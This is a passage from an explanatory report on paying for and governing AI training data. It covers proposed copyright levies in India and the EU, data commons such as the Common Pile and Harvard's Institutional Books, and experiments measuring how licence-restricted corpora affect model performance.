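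The same developer might owe nothing if it trained its chatbot outside India, even if it sold the chatbot to Indians. The Cyril Shroff Centre argues that Indian copyright law covers only copying that takes place in India. If this reading is right, the scheme would mostly charge companies that train in India, which are the companies the country wants to attract.

The Delhi High Court later weakened the plan's legal basis when, on 24 July 2026, it refused to stop OpenAI from using articles by the news agency ANI. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that Justice Amit Bansal provisionally found the training to be fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart to fair use. The judge also thought that developing a language model would be uneconomic if it "would require licenses from multiple sources". A single blanket licence would remove that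 obstacle, so the court and the committee disagree less about cost than it appears, but they still disagree about whether developers owe anything.

The law professor Arul George Scaria had raised this issue before the ruling. A statutory licence normally allows a use that would otherwise infringe copyright, such as playing a record on the radio. If training does not infringe, he argues, the payment is a tax on AI developers and the government should call it one. He says the government could then spend the money on other people as well as copyright owners. India's parliament could still change the law, but the plan has stalled. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that it was not ready.

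### Open Future's levy

On 10 November 2026 Open Future, a European think tank that works on open knowledge, published *Sharing the Value of AI training*, a plan for a levy that avoids several of these difficulties. The plan ties the payment to selling a model in the EU, wherever the developer trained it.

Suppose a Californian company trains a model in Texas on public web pages, including the hospital article, and sells access to Europeans. Those sales trigger the levy, which ignores the company's revenue elsewhere. If it earns $2 billion a year from selling access in the EU, then at an assumed rate of 1 percent it would pay $20 million into a single European fund. The company could avoid the charge only by leaving the European market, because the levy does not depend on where its data centres are.

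In exchange, the newspaper would lose its EU opt-out for articles that anyone can read. It could still put them behind a paywall, where the levy would not apply and a developer would need a separate licence. The levy would not change the law on chatbots that fetch articles to answer questions, so the newspaper could still sell or refuse permission for that use.

The fund would pay most of its money to creators and other rightholders through collecting societies. Authors and performers would have a guaranteed share that they could not waive, even in a contract with a publisher. The fund would also pay a fixed share to what Open Future calls stewards of publicly available content: libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and projects such as Wikipedia. Paul Keller, who directs policy at Open Future, had already argued in *Beyond AI and copyright* (2025) for paying to sustain the sources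 that models learn from. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* criticises India's plan because it gives these institutions nothing.

A university that trains a model for research would owe nothing, and neither would a company that releases one under an open-source licence. Payment would be due once somebody sold access to the open model. Open Future has not settled exactly which activities would require payment, how large each share should be, or how to count model use that has no separate price, which might include an assistant built into an office program.

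Earlier in 2026, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, had proposed a revenue-based levy on every company that sells or operates AI models commercially in Europe, including American and Chinese companies. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that developers would gain protection from liability for training on material accessible online, while private licensing deals could continue. Mensch would spend the money on new work and on Europe's cultural sectors. His levy is therefore closer to an arts fund, whereas Open Future's proposal would give existing creators a legal claim to payment.

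Mistral would benefit from either version because it faces the same legal uncertainty as its larger American competitors but has less money for lawsuits and licences. Open Future consulted Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, but takes sole responsibility for its plan.

The plan is a response to a European Commission consultation on copyright. The consultation aims both to pay creators better and to give AI developers easier access to their work. Open Future argues that individual deals cannot achieve both, because they leave out small creators and small developers. A levy can at least address both aims in one law. But the Commission has only asked for views, and Open Future's paper contains no legislative text.

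### What would a levy pay?

Suppose AI companies earn $10 billion a year from selling access to models in the EU, and the levy is 1 percent. The fund receives $100 million. If it shares this equally among 100 million works, each work earns $1 a year, before the societies deduct their costs.

An equal share per work pays the same for a forum post as for a novel. The next table divides the same 100 million works into three invented groups, with a total of 100 billion words. Payment by length would therefore be $1 per thousand words.

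| Kind of work | Number | Average length | Equal shares: each work | Equal shares: whole group | By length: each work | By length: whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1 million | 82,000 words | $1 | $1 million | $82 | $82 million |
| News articles | 9 million | 1,000 words | $1 | $9 million | $1 | $9 million |
| Forum posts | 90 million | 100 words | $1 | $90 million | $0.10 | $9 million |

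Changing the formula moves $81 million from people who post on forums to authors and publishers of books, without changing what any developer pays. India's working paper suggests other measures, such as website traffic, citations and awards. If the most-read million works attracted 80 percent of all reading, payment by readership would give them $80 each on average and leave about 20 cents for each of the others. The Cyril Shroff Centre objects that what readers value may be a poor guide to what a model learns. A model might learn more from an obscure paper on a rare disease than from one more popular recipe for banana bread.

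The stewards' share comes out of the same money. If they received 30 percent, the length-weighted payment for a book would fall from $82 to $57.40, and an author guaranteed half of that would get $28.70.

Equal shares also reward anyone who registers more works. If a company registered 10 million AI-generated images, each work's payment would fall to 91 cents and the company would collect about $9.1 million. The Cyril Shroff Centre doubts that societies could detect such works at reasonable cost, and CCIA warns that India's scheme would reward quantity over quality. Paying by length would not help, since models can write long books. A fund could pay only for works published before a certain date, but then newer works would earn nothing.

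### Are the payments too small to matter?

A levy of $1 a work each year would not persuade anybody to write a book. It is also far less than the roughly $3,000 a book in the *Bartz* settlement, though that was a single payment for piracy. The levy would matter more to owners of large catalogues. A newspaper group with 500,000 articles would receive $500,000 a year, while a poet with 40 poems would receive $40. For this reason, Scaria expects large music labels and publishers to be the only real winners in India.

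Big rightholders might still earn less under a levy than they do now. News Corp's contract with OpenAI is worth about $50 million a year, half of the hypothetical fund for all 100 million works. The contract covers more than training, so the comparison makes the levy look worse than it is, but it helps explain why big rightholders oppose fixed rates. The Copyright Alliance (2026), an American owners' group, told the Indian government that compulsory licences "severely devalue copyrighted works". Most small owners have no contract that a levy could replace.

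The fund might also pay only some of the owners. Music societies already hold unpaid royalties because they cannot match songs with owners or because several people claim the same song. If owners registered only 20 million of the 100 million works and the fund divided everything among those, each registered work would earn $5, which would include the other owners' shares.

A higher rate would help, but at 5 percent the average is still $5 a work. I think the better reply is that a levy doesn't have to provide creators with an income. A European Parliament (2025) study of copyright and AI argues that payment should encourage new work rather than protect income from old work. It cites evidence that creators produce less once they learn that developers train on their work. The study favours a statutory licence for this reason, though it predicts that AI users would bear most of the cost through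 higher prices. If the aim is new work, spending $100 million on 2,000 grants of $50,000 would probably achieve more than making 100 million payments of $1. Mensch's fund is designed to support new work. Its weakness is that a committee would choose the recipients, and most people whose work trained the models would get nothing.

### Whom would the societies represent?

A collecting society may know a lot about music publishers but very little about people who write software manuals or answer questions on forums. The Cyril Shroff Centre points to past mismanagement and corruption in collecting societies, and notes that India's plan would let members decide how to pay non-members, who would have no vote. Larger members could choose a formula that favours them. The worked example shows how much money depends on the formula.

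Open Future proposes guaranteeing authors a share of the money, which would protect a reporter from her publisher but not a forum user from a collecting society of novelists. Lawmakers could write the formula for dividing the money into the statute or give outsiders seats on the society's board. Researchers at the University of Southampton propose combining a compulsory licence with a trust, disclosure of training data and an audit body, so that someone other than the society could check the figures for owners.

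None of these schemes represents the patient in the hospital article. A copyright levy pays her nothing because she didn't write the article, and a developer that had paid the levy in full would still have to comply with the GDPR when using her words.

### Can payment replace the right to refuse?

Some authors object to helping build a machine that imitates them, or to helping a particular company, whatever they are paid. Open Future answers that they can restrict access to their work. That may be enough for a subscription newspaper, but an unknown illustrator who hides her portfolio from crawlers also hides it from customers. The Cyril Shroff Centre expects that a compulsory licence would lead more owners to put up paywalls, which would also limit ordinary readers' access. Authors who publish under share-alike licences would lose control over the terms of reuse. *Comments on DPIIT Working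 Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, from the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, objects that a mandatory licence disregards the conditions on which they agreed to share.

An opt-out within the paid scheme would be a compromise. The Cyril Shroff Centre suggests that fewer owners would use it than use the EU's present opt-out, because they would give up a payment by leaving. But a dollar probably wouldn't change their minds. With an opt-out, the scheme would become something like an extended licence, and developers couldn't use the works of owners who had left.

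International copyright law may limit the choice. Under the Berne Convention's three-step test, a country may create exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. According to Wolters Kluwer, a licence that covers only the copying needed for training could pass the second step, normal exploitation, because each work earns so little as part of a huge corpus, and fair payment can reduce the harm to owners. But removing every chance to refuse might be disproportionate however much owners are paid. A narrow licence also leaves developers exposed to copyright claims if a model memorises a text and repeats it, while a licence broad enough to cover those outputs is harder to justify. Open Future's plan would end opt-outs from training, but that might not have protected OpenAI in the Munich case about song lyrics.

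### US antitrust law

American owners who bargain together also risk violating the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits competitors from fixing prices. If fifty newspapers agreed to demand $10,000 each from OpenAI, and to sell nothing until it paid all of them, a court could treat the agreement as an illegal cartel, even though each paper could legally ask for that price on its own.

The two largest music societies, ASCAP and BMI, settled government antitrust cases in 1941 and still operate under court orders that require them to license anyone who asks. If the parties cannot agree on a fee, a federal judge sets it. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the societies' blanket licence was not automatically illegal. The licence offered immediate access to a whole catalogue, which no songwriter could sell alone, and songwriters remained free to make their own deals.

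A training collective could make the same argument, because no single publisher can license ten million web pages. The argument is strongest if members can also sell separately and the collective does not organise a boycott, but those conditions take away much of the collective's bargaining power. A publisher with a valuable archive can make its own deal and leave the collective with works that developers can more easily do without. A society under an order like ASCAP's cannot even threaten to withhold its catalogue.

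Congress could exempt owners from antitrust law. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, first introduced in 2018, would have allowed news publishers to negotiate jointly with large online platforms, but it never passed. Under a compulsory licence or a levy, the government would set the price, so owners would not need to agree on one among themselves.

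## What would a training-data commons be?

The fourth regime, a commons, leaves the rules to the community. The best-known argument about commons is that people will ruin whatever they share. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) gives the example of a pasture that anyone may use. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the money he earns from it, but everyone shares the cost of overgrazing. Suppose ten herdsmen share the pasture, and each extra cow earns its owner $100 and does $150 of damage, or $15 to each herdsman. The owner comes out $85 ahead, so he adds the cow. If all ten do the same, each earns $100 and loses $150.

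Hardin concluded that people have to make such a resource private or limit who may use it. He accepted coercion, such as taxes and parking fines, if most of the people affected had agreed to it.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel Memorial Prize for her work on commons, replied that users often make and enforce such agreements themselves. Hardin's pasture had no rules, which made it an example of open access. Ostrom and her colleagues screened over 500 case studies of shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. Of the 25 farmer-run irrigation systems they analysed, 18 performed well. She looked for particular rules that the successful groups had in common and found none, but she did find eight broader principles:

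- clear boundaries around the resource and the people who may use it
- rules that fit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits
- a say for most users in changing the rules
- monitors who are users or answer to them
- penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences
- quick, cheap ways to settle disputes
- a government that lets users make their own rules
- several layers of organisation, if the system is large

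Michael Cox and two colleagues later reviewed over 100 studies that assessed these principles, and about two thirds of the studies supported them.

Ostrom's results were less encouraging for people who cannot talk to each other. In one set of experiments, groups of eight could invest tokens in a shared resource, and would have earned the most by investing a total of 36. Theory predicted that selfish players would invest 64, and without communication the groups invested even more. The people who produce web text are in a similar position. A novelist, a forum moderator and a developer in another country have probably never met, and they have no meeting where they could agree on rules.

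### What can people overuse?

Data is nonrival, so it can't be used up the way a shared pasture can be overgrazed. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people can still exhaust the labour that keeps data usable. Somebody has to clean the text, record where it came from, defend its licences and pay for the servers. If large companies download the result and contribute nothing, a few volunteers and grant-funded staff do all of this work.

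Hardin also discussed pollution, which may be a closer comparison. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves the cost of treating it, and everyone downstream gets polluted water. Similarly, a company that publishes large numbers of machine-written pages earns money from them, while everyone who later trains on web text has to filter them out.

Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy lists five things that a community might share: data, computing power, models, evaluation tools and energy. He grades how developed existing institutions are for each of the forty combinations of these resources with Ostrom's eight principles for governing commons. Institutions for sharing data get the highest grades overall. The principle with the lowest grades is penalties, because most AI commons have no way to punish a rule-breaker except exclusion. The grades are his own judgements from the literature, and he does not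 present them as measurements.

He also claims that commons last longer if they share several of these resources. This is plausible because a group that owns its data but rents its computers depends on whoever owns the computers. But he supports the claim with examples and does not compare how long different commons survived. One example is BLOOM, a language model that an open scientific collaboration trained on a public supercomputer. It shows that such a group can build a model, but not that it can keep building them. OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers edit, is a counterexample because it has lasted while sharing little besides map data.

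### Open access and openly licensed corpora

Common Crawl, the free web archive, is open access. Anyone can download it, and the people who wrote its pages have no part in running it.

Several groups have built corpora from text that is out of copyright or under an open licence. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the research group EleutherAI published. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) presents another, which the French company PleIAs built. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes a third, which comes from Harvard's library.

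| Corpus | Size | Main sources | Who decides what goes in | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 8 terabytes | 30 sources, including code, research papers, government documents and wikis | EleutherAI and its collaborators | The open licence of each work, if it has one |
| Common Corpus | About 2 trillion tokens | Government records, old books and newspapers, science, code and web pages | PleIAs | The open licence of each work, if it has one |
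| Institutional Books | 983,004 volumes, or 242 billion tokens | Harvard Library books, mostly from the 19th and early 20th centuries | Harvard, relying on a shared library database of rights | Noncommercial use only at launch, and no redistribution |

Small models trained on the first two corpora have performed about as well as others of their size, but larger models need much more text. Langlais and colleagues note that recent models with published training-data sizes, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek v3, were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. That is 7 to 18 times the size of Common Corpus.

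Openly licensed text is hard to identify. To collect web pages for the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for the markers of three Creative Commons licences or dedications. This caught many pages by mistake, because a page may credit one openly licensed photograph and reserve all rights in the article around it. The team then checked the 1,000 largest websites by hand and kept only those that put all their content under such terms. They also had to watch for "license laundering", in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under an open licence they have no right to grant.

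The builders of these corpora disagree about what to include. PleIAs took most of its scientific papers from OpenAlex, a large catalogue that lists each paper's licence. Kandpal and colleagues excluded OpenAlex because its licence information is often wrong. They also left out text written by AI models, since courts have not settled whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. Another corpus, KL3M, excluded text under share-alike licences and ended up with almost nothing but government documents.

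The people who wrote the text had no part in these decisions. A volunteer who edited Wikipedia in 2008 agreed to a licence that permits reuse, and probably never thought about language models. Kandpal and colleagues concede this but note that most open licences cover all media "whether now known or hereafter devised". These corpora have a better legal basis than Common Crawl, but their makers govern them, not a community.

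### Three principles at Harvard

Harvard's corpus comes closer to what Ostrom described. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025) contrasts Harvard's controlled access with the Common Pile, which anyone may use for any purpose. At launch, people who wanted the Harvard books had to give their contact details and accept the terms. How closely the corpus fits Ostrom's description can be judged against three of her principles: boundaries, monitoring and penalties.

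The corpus has clear boundaries. It contains books that the rights database lists as out of copyright, and its users are the people who accepted the terms.

Monitoring is weaker. Harvard knows who asked for the books but cannot easily see what they did with them. Herdsmen who share a pasture can count each other's cows, but a company can add a million books to a corpus without outsiders noticing.

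Penalties are the hardest part. An irrigation group can give a farmer less water next week if he took too much this week. Harvard could refuse future releases to someone who broke the terms, but that person would still have the books already released. That threat matters only if the next release is valuable, so a steward who keeps improving a corpus has more influence than one who publishes it once.

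Users also need a say in changing the rules. Cargnelutti and colleagues asked for comments and said they wanted a community-led process, but Harvard wrote the first terms itself. Greg Leppert, the project's director, told a Wikimedia mailing list that the terms were a temporary experiment and that he eventually wanted to release the collection more openly. If he does, Harvard will give up much of the control that makes its corpus resemble a commons.

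### Data that communities govern

Some communities want more control than an open licence allows. Indigenous groups, for example, have argued that a people should collectively govern data about itself. Their principles, known as CARE, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. On this view, publishing recordings in an Indigenous language for free download without asking the community could violate the speakers' authority.

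Common Voice, a Mozilla Foundation project, is a looser arrangement. Volunteers record themselves reading sentences aloud so that developers can build speech software for many languages. Garrido-Merchán treats it as one of the clearest examples of a data commons and contrasts it with LAION-5B, a huge set of captioned images from the web. LAION withdrew the dataset after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, and re-released it after removing the suspected images. Common Voice's contributors at least chose to take part, but Mozilla releases the recordings into the public domain, so volunteers control what they give but not how developers use it.

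*Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) studied three disability organisations that wanted control over use as well. The organisations represent people with dwarfism or visual impairments, and each had assembled 400 photographs to help image generators portray its members better. The researchers interviewed a project leader from each, taught the three leaders about licensing in a 90-minute webinar, and then helped each leader write a licence.

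All three started from CC BY-SA, a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and has a share-alike rule. They preferred it to CC0, which gives up all rights. The researchers offered only these two starting points, so the choice mainly shows that the leaders wanted some conditions. They then added their own:

- An organisation in Kenya banned changes to its photographs, because people had previously turned pictures of disabled people into memes.
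- Another banned surveillance, discriminatory profiling and attempts to identify the people shown.
- An organisation for people with dwarfism banned use by for-profit companies, and any use in entertainment or by the pharmaceutical industry. It has long refused to help market treatments that would "correct" its members.

Some of these bans contradict the underlying licence, CC BY-SA, which lets anyone alter a work and sell the result. They also conflict with the usual definition of open data, which requires that use be allowed for any purpose. A corpus with the Common Pile's rules would have to reject the photographs. A community that wants its data in as many corpora as possible therefore has to give up the conditions it may care about most.

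Somebody also has to decide who speaks for the community. The three leaders made the final decisions about their datasets, but their organisations had internal disagreements. At one, the committee that ran the annual conference had moved members' registration data to a website the board could not access. The licences left enforcement unresolved. The Kenyan leader asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would respect them, and whether the organisation or the hosting platform was supposed to check.

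### Can conditions bind a developer who claims fair use?

A copyright licence gives permission on conditions, and a developer who does not need permission can ignore those conditions. If a US court decides that training is fair use, a developer can train on share-alike text without sharing anything. The same applies in the EU if the exception for text and data mining covers training and the owner has not opted out. A European community could publish a machine-readable opt-out alongside its licence, and commercial developers would then have to rely on the licence and meet its conditions.

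Commons licences therefore depend on the same lawsuits as newspapers' licence fees. If publishers defeat the fair use defence, volunteers who wrote under share-alike terms will also have a stronger claim, but they would still have to show that the trained model is an adaptation of their work. That would be easier if the model had memorised the text, as the Munich court found with song lyrics. A developer can easily credit its sources when it passes on a corpus, but Kandpal and colleagues point out that tracing a model's answer to particular training examples is still a research problem.

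A commons can also restrict use by contract. Harvard's books are out of copyright, so its restrictions rest on the agreement that each user accepts. That agreement can bind a developer even if training is fair use, but it doesn't bind one who gets the files from somebody else. A US court might also refuse to enforce a contract that merely recreates rights that copyright law doesn't grant.

Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024) summarises a broader tool proposed by the legal scholars Yaniv Benhamou and Melanie Dulong de Rosnay. Their Open Data Commons Licences would cover both copyright and personal data, and could limit what people use the data for. A photograph of a person with dwarfism, for example, is both a copyrighted work and personal data, but an ordinary Creative Commons licence deals mainly with the copyright. A data trust or another collective body would help manage the rights.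 Benhamou argued that the licence could also extend to models trained on the data, much as some open-source licences extend to software that incorporates the original code.

When Open Future described the proposal in March 2024, it still hoped communities would try it. The combination answers some objections to simple licences, since a trustee could negotiate and sue for people who don't have time to. But it also has the problems of its parts, because the copyright conditions are still subject to fair use and a trustee may not be able to exercise members' rights under the GDPR. The people in the photographs keep those rights whatever a court decides about copyright.

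### Is the open web closing?

English landowners once fenced off pastures that villagers had shared, a process called enclosure. Writers on the digital commons use the same word when owners restrict access to information. The comparison is only partly fair, because the villagers lost land they depended on. A newspaper that blocks a crawler withholds its own articles from developers, but people can still read them.

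Websites began blocking AI crawlers much more often in mid-2023, as their owners learned how developers were using web text. Langlais and colleagues cite *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 study of the websites behind C4, a popular corpus drawn from Common Crawl. The study, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that websites had fully blocked crawling for about 5 percent of C4's text and that terms of service restricted it for 45 percent. The blocks disproportionately affected well-maintained sources.

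The higher figure may overstate how much text developers have to exclude from training, because terms of service are usually written in ordinary language, which the Hamburg court did not accept as an opt-out. Both figures date from 2024. Publishers have since supported Really Simple Licensing, which suggests that many websites still want to restrict training or charge for it.

New blocks do more harm to newcomers than to established developers. A company that copied the web in 2022 still has its copy, while a university that starts now has to respect the blocks or risk a dispute. Langlais and colleagues add that the restrictions hinder search engines and research unrelated to chatbots.

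Openness can also expose developers to legal action. Rightholders forced EleutherAI's earlier corpus, the Pile, offline because it contained pirated books. A Dutch developer withdrew a language model called GEITje after complaints about its training data. Rightholders could act in both cases because they could see what the developers had used. A developer that keeps its corpus secret avoids this risk, so developers currently have a legal reason not to share.

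Much open material has barely reached AI corpora. Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the 1,000 largest websites in FineWeb, another corpus drawn from Common Crawl, and found that less than 2 percent of the pages overlapped. Many public documents are in PDFs that web crawlers miss, and others are still on paper. Libraries and governments can therefore add to the supply of open text even while news sites restrict theirs, although old books and official reports cannot replace current journalism.

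### Who pays?

Open Data Policy Lab's *Emerging Funding and Business Models for Data Commons* draws on a collection of more than 60 examples and describes ten of them. It groups their funding into three patterns:

| Funding | Example | What it shares | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | All of Us, United States | Health data, with a target of one million people | $1.5 billion over ten years from 2016 |
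| Philanthropy | Common Voice, international | Recordings of speech | Grants and donations; partners include Nvidia and the Gates Foundation |
| Members | OpenStreetMap, international | A map of the world | Donations, a conference and membership fees, which active contributors need not pay |

The Lab chose the ten for their variety, relied on what they publish about themselves, and did not judge whether their funding will last, so the table shows what people have tried but not how well it works.

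Each source of money has a weakness. All of Us had about $1,500 for each person it hoped to enrol, but its ten-year funding commitment began in 2016, and any later money depends on politicians. Donors can change their priorities. Members give a commons a steadier base and can vote on its direction, but most projects have far fewer supporters than OpenStreetMap, which has nearly 5 million registered users.

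A commons can also charge for use. INSIGHT, a British collection of 35 million eye images, sets its prices partly by the commercial value of the planned research. Researchers work on the images inside a secure system, which makes monitoring and penalties more practical because the hospital can end their access. This arrangement suits medical studies better than pretraining a frontier model, which needs huge amounts of data on the developer's own machines.

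Libraries mostly depend on grants. In August 2026 the Mellon Foundation gave HathiTrust, a digital library created by research libraries, $5 million over five years for a project called Transparent Books. That is $1 million a year, about a fiftieth of the yearly value of OpenAI's contract with News Corp. According to the newsletter Humane Ingenuity, one aim of the project is to develop financially self-sustaining services for academic and noncommercial research.

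### Does a commons subsidise the largest firms?

Critics object that free data gives the most help to those who need it least. A student and a frontier developer can both download the Common Pile, but only the developer has the computers to train a very large model on it and the customers to pay for the result. Garrido-Merchán calls this free-riding and notes that the companies best able to profit from a commons often contribute least to its upkeep.

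The usual reply is that large companies would have the data anyway. Creative Commons (2024) made this argument for a shared collection of books, noting that large companies already have "huge advantages when it comes to access to books". Suppose a collection costs $5 million to scan and clean. A company that spends $1 billion on training could easily pay for that, so a free version saves it half a percent of its training budget. A university group with $2 million could not have made the collection.

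Google scanned the books in Harvard's corpus, and the project's staff had to retrieve the files from a Google system, so publishing them gave Google little that it lacked. That is less true of Google's rivals. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI needs more data. Will library stacks be their next frontier?* reported in 2025 that Microsoft and OpenAI were increasingly looking to libraries for training material. Both companies made unrestricted gifts to the Harvard project, so they paid for part of the work, but they also helped to supply a kind of text that they wanted.

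The objection is strongest for data that no large company could easily get. Photographs that a dwarfism organisation chose with its members, or recordings of a language with few speakers, may be worth more to a frontier developer than another million old books. The communities that make such data are the least able to pay for its upkeep, and they have the best reason to attach conditions, even if fewer people use the data as a result.

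Conditions can put small companies at a disadvantage. Harvard's noncommercial terms kept out a two-person startup as well as Microsoft, and a large company can negotiate an exception more easily than a startup can. Open Future defends the restrictions because they let Harvard bargain with the largest laboratories for something in return. Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus* (2026), a plan for making library books available for AI training and research, also aims to avoid reinforcing the advantage of a few wealthy companies. Authors Alliance, a partner in Transparent Books, wants terms that serve research instead of technology companies. A library can decline to hand over its scans of books still in copyright, but for older books it has to rely on nobody else having published a copy.

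A levy like the one Open Future proposed would instead address free-riding by giving libraries and archives a share of the money. They could then leave their collections open to students and startups without having to find out which company had used the material.

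## Who could afford to train under each regime?

A legal regime can make a model worse by keeping data out of its training, or more expensive by making the developer pay for data. Researchers have measured the loss in performance by training similar models on different corpora. The losses are mostly modest, but all of these models are far smaller than frontier models.

### Training only on open text

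To test the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters (weights), each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The Common Pile model beat the models trained on three other openly licensed corpora on every test. A model trained on FineWeb, which collects web text regardless of licence, did best on most tests.

The Common Pile model came first on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, and on a test of school science. It did much worse on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The Common Pile has many research papers but few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport.

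The team then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training length on more than half of the tests and was especially good at coding, but those models dated from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most tests. The team trained the second model on 2 trillion tokens by running through the same mixture again and repeating some sources up to 16 times, which probably hurt its performance.

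Later experiments found similar gaps. *MixtureVitae* (2025) compares 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 300 billion tokens. Those trained on a mostly permissively licensed corpus performed nearly as well as those trained on the best unrestricted corpora. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on the Common Pile. It did better than other open models of its size, but worse than Comma and models trained on unrestricted data.

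Licences seem to matter little in post-training too. In *Multi-SFT* (2026), a conventional set of training examples gave better English results than a permissively licensed set for seven of nine models, mostly by modest margins. The conventional set also contained more English, so the licences may not explain the difference.

### Respecting opt-outs

A developer that respects opt-outs loses much less text, because it keeps everything whose owner hasn't opted out. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Excluding every site that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025 removed 8 percent of the tokens. The model trained on the filtered corpus averaged 42.8 percent across ten general tests, against 42.5 percent for the model trained on everything. Removing another 1,158 news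 publishers cut the corpus by a further 4 percent and gave an average of 42.6 percent. These small differences are probably noise.

News gets republished, which helps to explain the result. In the full corpus, 0.354 percent of documents shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times article. After the filtering, 0.267 percent still did, mostly because other sites had republished the text. A local newspaper that blocks crawlers may therefore withhold very little if other sites reprint its hospital article. The filtered model did lose some detail. It correctly answered 27.5 percent of questions about particular Times articles, compared with 28.9 percent for the unfiltered model.

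Medicine was an exception. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the blocked sites, then trained it further with the blocked medical sites restored. It scored 63.0 percent on questions about biomedical research, compared with 61.4 percent without those sites, and 46.9 percent on a test of public health and science facts, compared with 44.5 percent. Adding the medical sites made no consistent difference to a model at a much earlier stage of training.

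Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre used this filter for a much larger model. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The team listed the million largest English sites and the million largest in other languages, and fetched each site's robots.txt file in January 2025. If a file blocked AI crawlers, they removed the site's pages from every crawl back to 2013, which cut about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the rest. They kept the pages of any site whose file they could not find.

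Apertus did well against other models with published training data, especially on questions about particular countries and cultures. It was further behind models that publish only their weights:

| Model after post-training | Academic subjects (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 69.6% | 77.6% | 58.2% |
| OLMo 2 32B, data published | 77.9% | 88.2% | 52.9% |
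| Llama 3.3 70B, weights only | 87.5% | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, weights only | 86.6% | 88.6% | 70.0% |

The opt-outs probably explain little of the gap. The team suspects that it set the learning rate too low for the 70-billion-parameter model, so the model learned too slowly. Most of the other models had also received a kind of reinforcement learning that improves mathematics and coding, which the team had not yet used. Fan and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of how much opt-outs weaken a model because only the data differed, though it used a much smaller model.

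The Swiss institutions released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026). *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had more than four million downloads in its first year, and that it was catching up with its rivals but was still weak on key tasks.

### Books and newspapers in a small language

Norway's government wanted to know whether authors' work improved AI models, so that it could design a payment scheme. The national library led a project called Mímir, which trained 17 Norwegian models of 7 billion parameters with rightholders' consent. de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, report how each kind of text changed the average score, compared with a model trained without publishers' books and newspapers:

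| Text added | Change in score |
|---|---|
| All the publishers' books and newspapers | +6.7% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers only | +6.4% |
| Nonfiction books only | +3.2% |
| Fiction only | −1.4% |

The team trained the first model on the larger corpus from the start. It made the others by training the basic model further on the added text, so some of their gains may come from the extra training. The scores also combine very different tests, from translation to grammar. The last row is limited evidence for novelists, because no test measured creative writing, and the model trained on fiction produced more varied text.

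Training on newspapers helped in Norwegian but made almost no difference in Fan and colleagues' English experiment, probably because the web has many substitutes for an English newspaper but few for a Norwegian one. Owners of text in small languages may therefore have more bargaining power, but also fewer buyers.

Most of the benefit disappeared when the Norwegian team started from Mistral 7B, which had been trained mainly on English. Mistral 7B may have learned enough from other text, or its training data may already have included some of the Norwegian material. Nobody outside Mistral can tell which, because the company has not published that data.

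The Dutch model GPT-NL is the nearest thing to a test of training entirely with permission. The government allocated €13.5 million for it (*Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use*, CIO Platform, 2026). Its public corpus has 36 billion Dutch tokens found in no other pretraining corpus, and about 487 billion tokens of English, code, German and Danish (*GPT-NL Public Corpus*, 2026). Publishers added archives from more than 30 news titles, which TNO, the research institute leading the project, expected to double the high-quality Dutch text (*Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL*, 2025).

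Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports that GPT-NL summarised better than older models such as GPT-3 in early tests. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so this is a low standard. Open Future argues that news archives and public records cannot replace the variety of subjects and styles on the open web. A test version of GPT-NL has been in use since February 2026, and CENL's *KB becomes launching partner of GPT-NL* puts the public release at the end of the year.

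### How far are these models from the frontier?

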